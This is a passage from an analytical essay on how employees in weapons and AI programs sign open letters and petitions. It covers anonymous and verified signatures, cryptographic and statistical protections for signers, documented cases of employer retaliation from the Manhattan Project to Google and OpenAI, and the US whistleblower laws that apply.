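A survey that samples staff avoids some of these problems, because it also reaches people who would never sign a letter. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page ran one in 2020 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They asked 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Most were positive or neutral, and more were willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose. The survey suggests that the Maven protesters were not typical of their profession, though many people had assumed after Maven that the technology industry was hostile to the armed forces.

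The survey does not show that the Google letter misrepresented Google's staff. Its sample was small and covered many companies, and people who dislike the Pentagon may have been less willing to answer questions about it. Someone can also accept Pentagon money for research in general and still object to analyzing drone video. The survey is now six years old, and the dispute of 2026 was about whether companies could set any limits at all.

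No one appears to have published a similar survey of staff at the frontier AI companies in 2025 or 2026. The Chicago poll would be a reasonable model, since it used a secret ballot and offered a range of choices, including the one respondents' superiors preferred. But Compton, who commissioned it, had already advised direct military use, and Nichols used two of its five figures to support the Army's plans. A new survey would be more trustworthy if an outside body drew the sample and published the votes for every option.

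## What does an anonymous signature add, and what does it cost?

An anonymous signature adds the support of someone who probably still works in the program and might not have signed under their own name. But readers can't question the signer, follow their record or see what they risked. The signature's value depends mainly on who confirmed that the signer exists and works at the place listed. Cryptographers and economists have designed ways to make signing or reporting safer, but none of them works well in a very small team.

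### Four ways to handle a name

The organisers of a petition can treat each signer's name in one of four ways:

- Public: anyone can read it.
- Addressee only: the person who receives the petition learns who signed, but the public does not.
- Checked but hidden: a third party confirms that the signer belongs to the program and then withholds the name. This is verified anonymity.
- Unknown: nobody has confirmed anything, so ten signatures may come from one person with ten email accounts.

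Many organisers let each signer choose, so one letter can combine several arrangements.

| Letter | How the organisers handled names | Share unnamed in public |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Addressee only | All, while the petition stayed secret |
| Google letter on Project Maven, 2018 | Probably visible inside Google; press reports gave a count | All |
| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | 7 public, 6 hidden; no stated check | 46% |
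| Amazon letter, 2025 | Hidden | All |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Public or checked but hidden, as the signer chose | About half of the first 450 |
| Google letter against classified work, April 2026 | Public or hidden | About a third |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 867 public, 267 hidden on the first day | 24% |

The Amazon letter is the extreme case, since none of its more than 1,000 signers gave a name. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*, reported that staff had written to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other senior leaders, warning that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth".

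### The sealed envelope of 1945

Szilard's colleagues signed a petition meant only for the President. Szilard asked that nobody open it except "the person authorized to open the President's mail", according to the Army's list of the papers, which Gest found in the National Archives. The envelope was listed as "supposedly" containing the petition, with an unknown number of signatures, so it was apparently still sealed when Colonel Nichols sent the papers to Groves on 25 July.

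The sealed envelope protected the signers, but it also helped Nichols, who claimed that the better-informed scientists had not supported Szilard. The best evidence against that claim was the list of names inside the envelope, which Groves was not supposed to open.

Gest described the surviving envelope as brown, nine inches by twelve, with the president's address handwritten. Someone tore it open roughly, and it has no official mark of receipt. Inside he found a single sheet with 12 signatures, including those of Szilard and Wigner, although the archive holds nine signed sheets in all.

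The one person the signers had trusted with their names never saw them, but somebody else did. Nobody seems to have recorded who opened the envelope or when. Captain Arneson misstated the petition's request in his memorandum, so he may never have read it, or he may have read it and simplified it badly. The signers depended on every official who handled the envelope to protect their privacy, and they had no way to find out whether those officials had done so.

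### Who checked the unnamed signers

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies each unnamed signer only by employer and by whether they still worked there. The signers did not explain how anyone had confirmed this. In practice the seven named signers vouched for the other six, because they would have lost credibility if one of their anonymous colleagues had turned out to be invented. That is a reasonable guarantee for thirteen people, who could easily have known one another, but it would be a poor one for a thousand.

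The outside organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" could not rely on knowing the signers personally, so they required proof of a Google or OpenAI email address, even from signers who withheld their names, according to the French technology site Clubic. Engadget described all the signers as verified current employees. Clubic wrote that former employees had also signed, which is hard to reconcile with the email check because companies normally close employees' addresses when they leave.

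A company email address does not show whether a signer is a researcher who has tested a model or someone in the sales team. Checking it may also expose the signer. If the organisers sent a confirmation message to the address, it passed through the employer's mail system, and a company trying to find the signers could search for it there.

*Pacing the Frontier* lists each anonymous signer by company. The organisers knew the identity of at least one signer who appears under another name. According to Mowshowitz, the OpenAI researcher listed as roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had thought the pen name "cooler". A pen name is more useful to readers than "Anonymous", because people who have followed roon's posts can judge him by what he has written before. A few of the 867 signers counted as named gave only a single name, which is hardly enough to identify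 them outside their own team.

Whoever checks the signers' identities may end up holding a list of names that a court, a hacker or an employer's lawyers can pursue. *Resilient civic participation*, by IPTF, a privacy project hosted by the Ethereum blockchain network, describes the usual chain of signer, organiser and verifying authority as brittle for this reason. Its main example is the European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the European Union. In 18 of the 27 member states, signers must give a state authority their national identity or passport number along with their name, address, date of birth and nationality. IPTF promotes cryptographic alternatives, so it has an interest in stressing this weakness, but the weakness is real. An organiser can remove most of the danger by deleting the names after checking them, but then nobody can repeat the check.

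### What a hidden name gains

Without its anonymous signers, the 2024 letter would have had no current OpenAI employees. Former employees could describe only what the company had hidden before they left, so the four current employees were the only signers in a position to know whether the complaint about secrecy was still true there in June 2024.

Anonymity also removes some of the motives that critics attribute to people who sign open letters, such as impressing the public or pleasing the boss. Removing the second motive matters most when the boss has signed too. An Anthropic employee who signed anonymously in July 2026 got no credit for agreeing with the chief executive. When an employer supports a letter, an anonymous signature may therefore be better evidence of sincerity than a public one.

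Most people who withhold their names probably have something to fear. In 2024, four of the five signers who were still employed stayed anonymous. In February 2026, when the signers opposed a deal that their employers were negotiating, about half did. In July, when Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the letter, about a quarter did. The letters differed in other ways, including who organised them and how many people signed, so the pattern is only suggestive.

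### What a hidden name loses

Reporters could ask Daniel Kokotajlo what he had seen at OpenAI, but not the four anonymous signers who still worked there. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained on the day the letter appeared that the signers called the company reckless but offered few details. A named signer can supply those details later, as William Saunders did when he told the Senate about OpenAI's security. An unnamed signer would have to give up anonymity to do so.

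Anonymity also prevents readers from following a signer's views over time. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed by name in 2024 and again in July 2026, by which time Ziegler worked at Anthropic. Readers can see that both have worried about AI for at least two years, and that Ziegler still did after changing employers. They can't tell whether the six anonymous signers of 2024 also signed again or changed their minds.

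Anonymity makes a signature a weaker costly signal. In the invented example of the thousand secret programs, an anonymous signature would fall between the one that risked a job and the one that risked nothing, because the signer faces consequences only if exposed. The four OpenAI staff of 2024 took a real risk, since one indiscreet colleague could have identified them. But readers could not see how large that risk was, and had reason to count it for less than Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity.

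Finally, readers may suspect that the organisers padded the list. They can test how much this matters by counting only the named signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 on its first day, including several chief scientists, so padding could not have changed its meaning much. The right-to-warn letter had seven, including one current employee. The Amazon letter had none, so its credibility depends entirely on the organisers' honesty and care.

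### How auditors treat anonymous reports

The closest experiments come from accounting. After a series of frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, to give employees of companies traded on American stock exchanges an anonymous channel for complaints. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) presents the work of James Hunton and Jacob Rose as the first study of how such channels affect the investigations that follow.

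Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, gave 83 experienced audit committee members an allegation that senior executives had falsified financial reports. The researchers varied whether the allegation came through an anonymous channel and how much it threatened the committee member's own reputation. Members found the allegation less credible and chose to spend less on investigating it when it was anonymous, and also when it threatened their reputations. The average budget was about $24,000 for an anonymous complaint and $40,000 for a named one, according to the business magazine strategy+business.

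In 2014 Bentley University, where Hunton worked, concluded that he had fabricated the data behind two other articles, and journals went on to retract more than 30 of his papers. The $16,000 difference and the finding itself are therefore unreliable without support from researchers who did not use his data.

Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) offer some support in *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, where the people who run companies' internal audits also judged anonymous reports significantly less credible than named ones. Rose worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent check, but Hunton was not an author of this one.

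Guthrie and colleagues also found that the executives gave lower credibility ratings to allegations that someone had exploited a serious weakness in the company's controls, yet devoted more resources to investigating them. That makes sense, because a doubtful allegation may be worth checking if the problem it describes would be very serious. An official could reasonably treat an anonymous warning about a dangerous AI model in the same way.

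The magazine also mentions research from the National Bureau of Economic Research that found the share of frauds exposed by whistleblowers fell from 21 to 16 per cent after the law created the anonymous channels. This before-and-after comparison cannot show that anonymity caused the fall, since regulators or auditors may have caught more frauds themselves.

Hunton and Rose noted a reason other than prejudice to distrust an anonymous complaint: it may lack details, and the investigator cannot go back and ask for them. A later experiment, *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, supports using a system that lets investigators exchange messages with an unnamed whistleblower. Organisers of petitions could copy this by passing journalists' questions to the anonymous signers and publishing the answers.

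Readers of an open letter lack the single detailed accusation and the power to investigate it that an audit committee has. Unnamed signatures may also do less harm when they appear among hundreds of named ones. No published experiment seems to have tested how the share of unnamed signers affects how much readers believe a petition.

### Releasing all the names at once

People who are afraid to sign are often afraid of signing first. If an employer is willing to dismiss three people over a letter, the first three to sign publicly may all lose their jobs. If 60 names appear on the same day, each signer's chance of dismissal is 5%, and lower still if the employer worries about how the dismissals would look.

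The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a general solution in 2012, which they called an information escrow. They had in mind, among other cases, victims of sexual harassment who would accuse someone only if they knew that others had the same complaint. For a petition it would work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the text inside the program, with a threshold of, say, 60 signatures and a deadline.
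2. Each supporter sends their name and proof of employment to an agent outside the company, who confirms it and tells nobody.
3. If the deadline passes with fewer than 60 names, the agent destroys them.
4. If the sixtieth supporter signs in time, the agent publishes all the names together.

Unlike anonymous signing, an escrow eventually gives readers a name for every signature, so they can question the signers and see that each accepted a risk. Something loosely similar already happens on Coworker.org, a website for employee petitions. Its help page *Technical Support and Privacy* generally advises against pen names and says that many people who start a petition feel better about using their real name once a substantial number of colleagues have signed.

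The agent still holds a list, so the weakness that IPTF described remains. If the threshold were 60, an employer could also have 59 loyal employees sign in bad faith. The next real supporter would then trigger publication, and the company would know who it was. This is far-fetched with a threshold of 60, but it would be easy with a threshold of three, because the company would need only two loyal employees.

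An escrow also works badly in a small team because few people can sign. If six people have seen a worrying test result, the organisers have to set the threshold at perhaps four. A manager can dismiss or reassign four people, so signing together gives them little protection. If only three sign, the agent destroys the names, and the public never learns that half of those who saw the result were alarmed.

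### Proving membership without a checker

"How to Leak a Secret", a 2001 paper by the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, introduced the ring signature. In their example, a cabinet member wants to leak a story about the prime minister to a journalist. The journalist must be certain that the source is in the cabinet, without anyone learning which member it is.

In this method, each person on a list has a public key, which anyone can look up, and a private key, which only that person holds. Anyone can use a public key to turn a number x into another number y, but only the owner of the matching private key can turn y back into x. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are on the list, and Ben wants to sign a message.

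1. Ben derives a secret-code function E from the text of the message and picks a random starting number v.
2. He picks random numbers x₁ for Ann and x₃ for Cat, and uses their public keys to compute y₁ and y₃. He needs no help from either woman, and they need not know.
3. He looks for the one value of y₂ that satisfies E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v, where ⊕ is a standard way of combining two numbers bit by bit. The calculation starts at v and has to return to v, which is why the authors called it a ring.
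4. He uses his private key to find the x₂ that produces this y₂. Nobody without a private key from the list could complete the ring.
5. He publishes the message, the three public keys, v, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Anyone can compute the three y values and check that the ring closes.

All three x values look equally random, so a reader can tell that one of Ann, Ben and Cat signed, but not which one. Even someone who later obtained all three private keys could not tell. Ben doesn't need an organiser to check him, and there is no list of signers for a court to demand.

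A ring signature shows that someone in a group signed without revealing who, so one person could produce ten of them and pass for ten petitioners. In 2004, Joseph Liu, Victor Wei and Duncan Wong described a remedy, the linkable ring signature. Each signature contains a tag computed from the signer's private key, so two signatures by the same person carry the same tag. Readers can then count signers without learning who they are. The drawback is that anyone with a signer's private key can now tell which signature is theirs. An employer that issued the keys and kept copies could identify every signer. One that kept no copies could demand that each employee produce their tag, and suspect anyone who refused.

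Anonymous signatures also give less protection when the list of possible signers is short. If 40 people sign from a list of 5,000, an employer with no other information should put the chance that any given employee signed at 0.8%. If four people sign from a team of six, the chance is 67%, and if all six sign, the employer knows who signed. Office gossip, writing style and past arguments with a manager raise the chance further for some employees.

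Ben could hide better by putting the whole company on the list. But readers would then know only that an employee had signed, perhaps a lawyer or a cook, and would lose the reason for giving the warning special weight. A ring limited to the people who saw a particular test gives the signature the most insider standing but the least anonymity.

### Adding noise

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied a harder case, in which the employer can guess who spoke from what happens next. Their 2019 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* models a manager who may be misbehaving, an employee who would know, and an outside inspector who receives the employee's report in confidence. The manager sees only whether the inspector intervenes, and warns the employee, "If an inspector comes, I will punish you."

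If an inspector comes only when an employee complains, a visit proves that the employee spoke. A manager who threatens to retaliate can therefore keep the employee quiet without ever carrying out the threat.

Now suppose the inspector visits 70% of the time after a complaint and 30% of the time without one. Complaining raises the employee's chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points instead of 100, so the manager has to threaten a punishment two and a half times as severe to have the same effect. He must also carry it out in the 30% of cases where an inspector comes although the employee said nothing, and so lose or antagonise loyal staff. Many managers would be unwilling to do this. The drawback for the inspector is that he makes some pointless visits and ignores some genuine complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that an inspector who responds too faithfully to reports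 will stop receiving them.

A staff ballot could protect people who say they are worried by adding random noise to the recorded answers. A computer would record every "yes, I am worried" as a yes, but would change each "no" to a yes with a probability of one in five, so a recorded yes would not prove that the person had answered yes. An ordinary petition could not use this method, because it would mean printing the names of people who had not signed. In 2023 Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues reported a survey of this kind at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They added noise to the recorded answers about harassment by supervisors, and after they corrected for it, the rates of reported physical and sexual harassment were nearly four times as high as when they asked directly.

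In a company of 1,000 people, of whom 200 are worried, the ballot would record about 360 yeses, because about 160 of the 800 people who said no would be recorded as saying yes. Anyone could subtract 200 (20% of the 1,000 employees) from 360 and divide by 0.8 to estimate that 200 people are worried. The estimate would usually be within about 30 of the true number. An employer who punished everyone with a recorded yes would punish about 160 people who had said no. The protection also makes each answer weaker evidence for readers. A worried employee is five times as likely as an unworried one to have a recorded yes, so a single yes can never have a likelihood ratio above 5, however good that person's evidence is.

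The inspector's version of the idea can protect even a single witness, as long as the inspector's visits look routine and the questions don't reveal information that only the witness could have given. The ballot fails when the team is small. If two people on a team of ten are worried, it would record between three and four yeses on average. If none are worried, it would still record four or more about one time in eight. Nobody could reliably tell the two teams apart, and reducing the noise enough to fix this would remove most of the protection.

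## How do employers retaliate, and what does that do to the warning?

Employers and officials in weapons and technology programs have threatened critics' liberty, jobs, security clearances, earned pay, reputations and ability to organise with colleagues. But there is little proof that anyone lost a job simply for signing a petition. The clearest case is SpaceX, which fired eight engineers over an open letter. Other employers have nearly always given another reason for dismissals, and sometimes that reason was fair. Fear of retaliation probably changes warnings more often than retaliation does.

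| What the critic may lose | Example | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Groves drafted a request in 1942 to intern Szilard, and in 1945 he looked for evidence against him | No internment and no charge |
| Job | Google dismissed dozens of people after the 2024 sit-ins over Project Nimbus | The workers complained to the US labour board |
| Security clearance | The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954 | His work for the government ended |
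| Earned pay | OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose vested equity | OpenAI dropped the threat after press reports |
| Reputation | Groves wrote in an official memo that Szilard was loyal only to himself | Szilard lost his place in atomic research |
| Means of organising | Google shut many internal mailing lists, according to a former engineer | Organisers in 2026 recruited signers privately |

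### Groves's search for evidence

Groves wanted to lock Szilard up long before the petition. In October 1942 Arthur Compton tried to move Szilard out of the Chicago laboratory, then worried that he might leave the project. Groves drafted a letter for the Secretary of War to send to the Attorney General, calling Szilard an "enemy alien" and asking that he be interned until the war ended. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein 2015) reproduces the draft. Nobody sent the letter, and according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, only a hasty telegram from Compton stopped it.

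Army agents followed Szilard. In June 1943, when security officials recommended ending the surveillance, Groves refused "despite the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on something vital. The Army also wanted Szilard's patents on the chain reaction. According to a comment by his biographer William Lanouette on Wellerstein's article, Groves took Szilard off the payroll while they negotiated over the patents.

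On 4 July 1945, the day after the date on Szilard's first draft, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, who was Winston Churchill's science adviser. He asked what Cherwell and Szilard had talked about when they met in Washington in May 1943. Groves wrote that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation" on security, and that he himself was collecting all the facts "in order to prevent any unjustified action". Gene Dannen, who runs an online archive on the decision to use the bomb, explains the letter's purpose in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. If Szilard had told Cherwell any secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act, the main US law against disclosing military secrets.

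Dannen inferred the motive, since the letter mentions neither the Act nor the petition. The inference is good, because Groves could hardly have had any other reason to care about a two-year-old conversation with a foreign official. The letter's date shows that Groves began this search a month before Hiroshima, not after the bombing of Japan, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has it.

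Cherwell's reply of 12 July was useless to Groves. Cherwell remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". When he asked about a point from their earlier work at Oxford, Szilard refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government. Szilard had mostly talked about how to prevent an arms race. According to Wellerstein, the files contain other signs that Groves was trying to build an espionage case at about this time, but it came to nothing.

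It is less clear that Groves was punishing Szilard for the petition. A memo that Groves had drawn up on 1 June, a month before the petition's first draft, described Szilard as "untrustworthy and uncooperative" and kept on "at a large salary solely for security reasons". Groves thought Szilard was easier to watch inside the project than outside it. The petition probably gave Groves a new reason to look for something he had wanted since 1942.

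### Nichols's warning and the end of Szilard's atomic career

After Japan's surrender, Colonel Nichols wrote to remind Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied, and warned that loose talk, particularly by people "now or formerly connected with the project", endangered the nation's future. The letter does not mention the petition, and it is so general that Nichols may have sent the same text to others. But Szilard was trying to publish the petition that month, so he had reason to read the letter as a threat. The warning also covered people who had left the project, whom the Army could no longer fire.

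Szilard lost his job in atomic research in 1946. Lanouette says Groves worked behind the scenes to stop the renewal of Szilard's contract that spring. According to the Department of Energy, Szilard hoped to join the newly founded Argonne National Laboratory and study civilian uses of atomic energy there, but the laboratory rejected him, mainly because of Groves's influence. He became a professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago instead. Groves later told an interviewer that any employer would have fired such a man "as a troublemaker".

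This is the best evidence of retaliation against any signer of the 1945 petition, although Groves had so many other complaints about Szilard that nobody can tell how much the petition contributed.

### Did the other signers lose their jobs?

Szilard was famous enough to find another post, but most of his co-signers were junior. In a note to Szilard's petition, Dannen describes two undated lists he found in the same archive file. They sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and, for many of them, give the date they stopped working for the project. Dannen dates one list to late 1945 and the other to late 1946, and thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used them for "administrative retaliation".

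If Dannen's dating is right, the lists show that an official had the signers' names by late 1945, although the signers had meant only the president to see their names. The lists are weaker evidence of dismissals. Dannen quotes no order to dismiss anyone or refuse anyone a clearance. An official planning dismissals would have had little use for the dates on which people had already left, though he might have wanted those dates to keep them from coming back.

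The headings "Important" and "Not Important" fit at least as well with an attempt to check or defend what Nichols had told Groves in July, that the better-informed scientists had not supported Szilard. An official doing this would have needed to know how senior the signers were.

People were also leaving for ordinary reasons. Many of the project's scientists returned to universities after the war, and in July 1946 the Met Lab became the Argonne laboratory. A list of people who had refused to sign would therefore show many departures too. A fair test would compare the 70 signers with the 155 to 180 others who could have voted in the Chicago poll, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

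The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few signers kept working in the weapons industry. Many could not get a security clearance, while others objected to making such weapons. The museum gives no figures, and those who objected would have left without any pressure. At least two signers did well in the atomic program. Eugene Wigner, who had carried the petition to Oak Ridge, became research director of the laboratory there in 1946. Larned Asprey, a junior chemist in uniform when he signed, joined Los Alamos in 1949. So there was no general ban on signers, but some junior people may still have lost clearances over the petition.

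Officials did hold petitions against people when deciding on clearances. Wellerstein mentions that the Navy refused to clear Compton early in the war because he had signed "one too many dubious petitions". Compton went on to run the laboratory where Szilard's petition began. Oppenheimer, who had not signed it, lost his clearance in 1954 after a four-week hearing about his past associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols, by then a senior official of the Atomic Energy Commission, helped organise the hearing.

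### Dismissals at Google

No published report seems to name anyone whom Google punished for signing the 2018 letter on Project Maven. Google could not easily have dismissed some 4,000 signers, and its managers were trying to calm the staff. The employees known to have left over Maven resigned.

In August 2019 Google employees petitioned the company to refuse business from three US immigration agencies. By the end of the year Google had dismissed Laurence Berland, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman, who had all publicly signed the petition, Silicon UK reported. It also dismissed Rebecca Rivers, who had protested against company policies she thought harmed gay and transgender people, and Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up message telling colleagues about their labour rights.

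Google said the first four workers it dismissed had broken its data-security rules. It does not seem to have dismissed the petition's other signers, so signing cannot have been the whole reason. However, Fortune (2021) reports that the labour board's regional director found enough in the workers' complaints to accuse Google of trying to discourage staff from legally protected activity. Google denied wrongdoing. Berland settled privately in July 2021.

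The board's judge then ordered Google to hand over more than 1,500 documents it had tried to keep confidential, according to Masmoudi, a Harvard law student who followed the case. Some concerned "Project Vivian", Google's effort to discourage its staff from forming a union. Style Magazine's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* reported that Google said it had decided not to use the ideas of the consultants it had hired for this. In March 2022 Google settled with the four remaining dismissed workers and with two others who said it had questioned and disciplined them unlawfully. The terms are secret. According to Masmoudi, Spiers was only partly satisfied, because she thought workers had "no real recourse" against a company prepared to fight them in court.

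The largest dismissals followed protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours. Google fired 28 people within two days (Alba and Love, 2024) and more later. According to Claims Journal, workers said in a complaint to the labour board that about 50 people had been dismissed or placed on leave. They asked for their jobs back, and no ruling appears to be public.

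Axios' *Google's idyllic campus image shattered by protester firings* (2024) quotes a memo by Chris Rackow, Google's head of security, who wrote that the protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and "physically impeded the work of other Googlers". The campaign behind the sit-ins said that some of those dismissed had only been bystanders, which Google denied. Google had strong grounds for dismissing people who occupied an office for a whole working day, since few employers would allow that for any cause, but those grounds would not justify dismissing a bystander.

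In 2025 a DeepMind engineer in London joined several hundred colleagues in signing a request that Google restore its pledge against weapons and surveillance work. According to the engineer, HR managers then discouraged him from criticising the change or linking Google to Israel's conduct in Gaza. He kept handing out flyers, one of which read "Is your paycheck worth this?" He says Google dismissed him in September 2025, and he has taken the company to an employment tribunal, alleging unfair dismissal, discrimination and retaliation against a whistleblower (Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*).

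Google says the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions within its policies. It also says he resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*. Google and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru also disagreed about whether she resigned or was fired in 2020. Even by his own account, the engineer kept his job for months after signing and lost it only after the flyers.

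In 2026 Alex Turner organised a letter and lobbied Google's most senior scientists, and Sofia Liguori signed a letter and helped lead a demonstration outside DeepMind's office. Both resigned. Signing alone has apparently been fairly safe at Google, and the people at risk are those who organise or protest inside the building.

### SpaceX, Microsoft and the AI companies

SpaceX fired eight engineers in 2022 for their part in an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. The company's president told staff that the letter had made colleagues feel pressured to sign something they did not believe. The labour board issued a complaint against SpaceX but dropped it in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026)). It did so because another agency had decided that SpaceX belonged with the airlines and railways, which are outside the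 labour board's authority (Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*). SpaceX has since bought xAI, so the case is relevant to xAI staff who are thinking of signing a letter.

Microsoft also dismissed two employees who organised a protest about Gaza at its headquarters in 2024. According to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), security staff had told them to move to public land nearby, and Microsoft said they had broken company policy and ignored those instructions. A lawyer at the labour board later found the dismissals lawful.

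At OpenAI, the disputes have been about how employees handled information. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024, telling him it was for sharing a document with outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. He said on a podcast that June that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending its board a memo about poor security, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 are in a similar dispute over whether they mishandled sensitive information.

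Outsiders cannot settle either dispute. Safety researchers often need to discuss their work with people outside the company, so an employer that reads its confidentiality rules strictly has grounds to dismiss many of them. It would help to know whether OpenAI punishes the same conduct in people who have not criticised it, but only OpenAI has the records to answer that.

There seems to be no good public survey of how many staff at frontier AI companies fear retaliation. The nearest measure is the share of current employees signing a letter who withhold their names. That share was highest when their employers opposed the letter or were likely to resent it.

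### How often whistleblowers suffer reprisals

Studies of other workplaces find very different rates of retaliation, depending on which whistleblowers they count. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined large corporate frauds in the United States in a 2010 paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Of the employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were known, 82 per cent were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

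The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from improper treatment, surveyed the federal workforce in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats.

The second figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary report, because the first study includes only cases serious enough to become public scandals. Neither figure applies directly to petitions, because most petitions accuse nobody of a crime and a person who signs with 4,000 others is much harder to single out than a lone accountant. The organisers of a small letter are closer to the accountant's position.

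### Fewer signers, and later ones

The best evidence that fear keeps people silent is the survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, who reported far more harassment once random noise protected their answers. The effect of fear is harder to isolate in open letters. The four current OpenAI staff who signed in 2024 were a tiny share of the company, and far more people signed in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the letter. But the 2026 letter also asked for less and had professional organisers.

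Retaliation also delays warnings. The right-to-warn letter appeared twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, which suggests that some signers had waited for the release. Szilard wanted to publish his petition in August 1945 and gave up when the Army classified it again.

Liguori gave her reasons to the press only when she resigned in October 2026, almost six months after Google signed the Pentagon agreement. Fear can cause such delays, but so can other motives. Because Turner still hoped to persuade his managers, he avoided journalists until he had left.

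Former employees are freer to speak, so they make up a larger share of signers, as happened in 2024. The company can always reply that it has fixed the problem since they left. This is worse when an employer punishes staff by dismissing the people who were following the danger. The three researchers dismissed in October 2026 can still describe what they saw at OpenAI up to then, but they will not see its next model before the public does.

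### Vaguer texts

William Saunders's Senate testimony about OpenAI's security suggests that at least one signer of the 2024 letter had specific concerns that the letter left out. A threat of dismissal or a lawsuit can lead signers to omit the details that outsiders could check, so outsiders have to take the signers' word.

Fear of retaliation does not explain every vague letter. *Pacing the Frontier* disclosed no facts even though two employers supported it, and Szilard chose to leave his forecasts out of the petition. It is reasonable to blame retaliation for a vague text only if the signers had something specific to say and later said it when they were safe.

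### When punishment spreads the warning

Retaliation can also spread a warning to people who would not otherwise have heard it. Liguori learnt about Project Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters in 2024, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS). The London office had no protest movement then, and she first responded by buying a Palestine hoodie and wearing it to work. Two years later she was organising demonstrations. OpenAI's threat to vested equity likewise made its exit agreements a national story, and the dismissals of October 2026 led a congressman to take up the researchers' case.

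More publicity did not always change the employer's mind, and Google kept the Nimbus contract.

Punishment makes a warning more believable only if the signers expected it when they signed, because their willingness to accept it shows that they were sincere. Kokotajlo, for example, expected to be punished when he refused OpenAI's terms. Someone who lost their job after thinking it was safe to sign has suffered as much, but their signature doesn't show that they were willing to be punished.

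Readers may also take the punishment as a sign that the employer has something to hide. In the earlier invented example, 48 insiders sign although they may lose their jobs, and 30 of them work in dangerous programs, so the chance that a signer's program is dangerous is 62.5%. Suppose employers then dismiss 60% of the signers in dangerous programs and 40% of those in safe ones. About 18 of the 25 people dismissed come from dangerous programs, so the chance for a dismissed signer is about 71%. If employers dismiss signers at the same rate in both kinds of program, the chance stays at 62.5%. Managers also dislike being embarrassed by false alarms, so a dismissal is modest evidence at best.

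Retaliation also gives the public something to argue about other than the warning. After the Nimbus sit-ins, Google said protesters had blocked offices and frightened colleagues, and much of the press coverage was about the firings instead of what the Israeli government did with Google's technology. The argument over OpenAI's three researchers has likewise focused on how they handled documents. An employer that cannot easily answer a warning may benefit from an argument about the conduct of the people who gave it.

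## Which signers does the law protect?

American law protects an employee who privately reports a danger to an official more than one who signs an open letter about it. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts to particular recipients, such as a regulator or a supervisor. A petition is usually public, and most petitions object to lawful conduct. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticized this gap in 2024. Legislators have since closed part of it, but mainly for people who report to officials.

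| Law, December 2026 | Who has protection | What they may raise | With whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act, US | Private-sector employees, but not supervisors, managers or independent contractors | Pay and working conditions, raised jointly | Employer, colleagues or the public | The labour board can order the job back with back pay |
| Federal contractor laws, US | Employees of federal contractors | Illegality, gross waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, responsible managers | The agency can order the job back and compensation |
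| SEC Rule 21F-17, US | Anyone, including former staff | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC fines the company; staff who reported to it can sue over retaliation |
| SB 53, California | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, a federal authority, responsible people in the company | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
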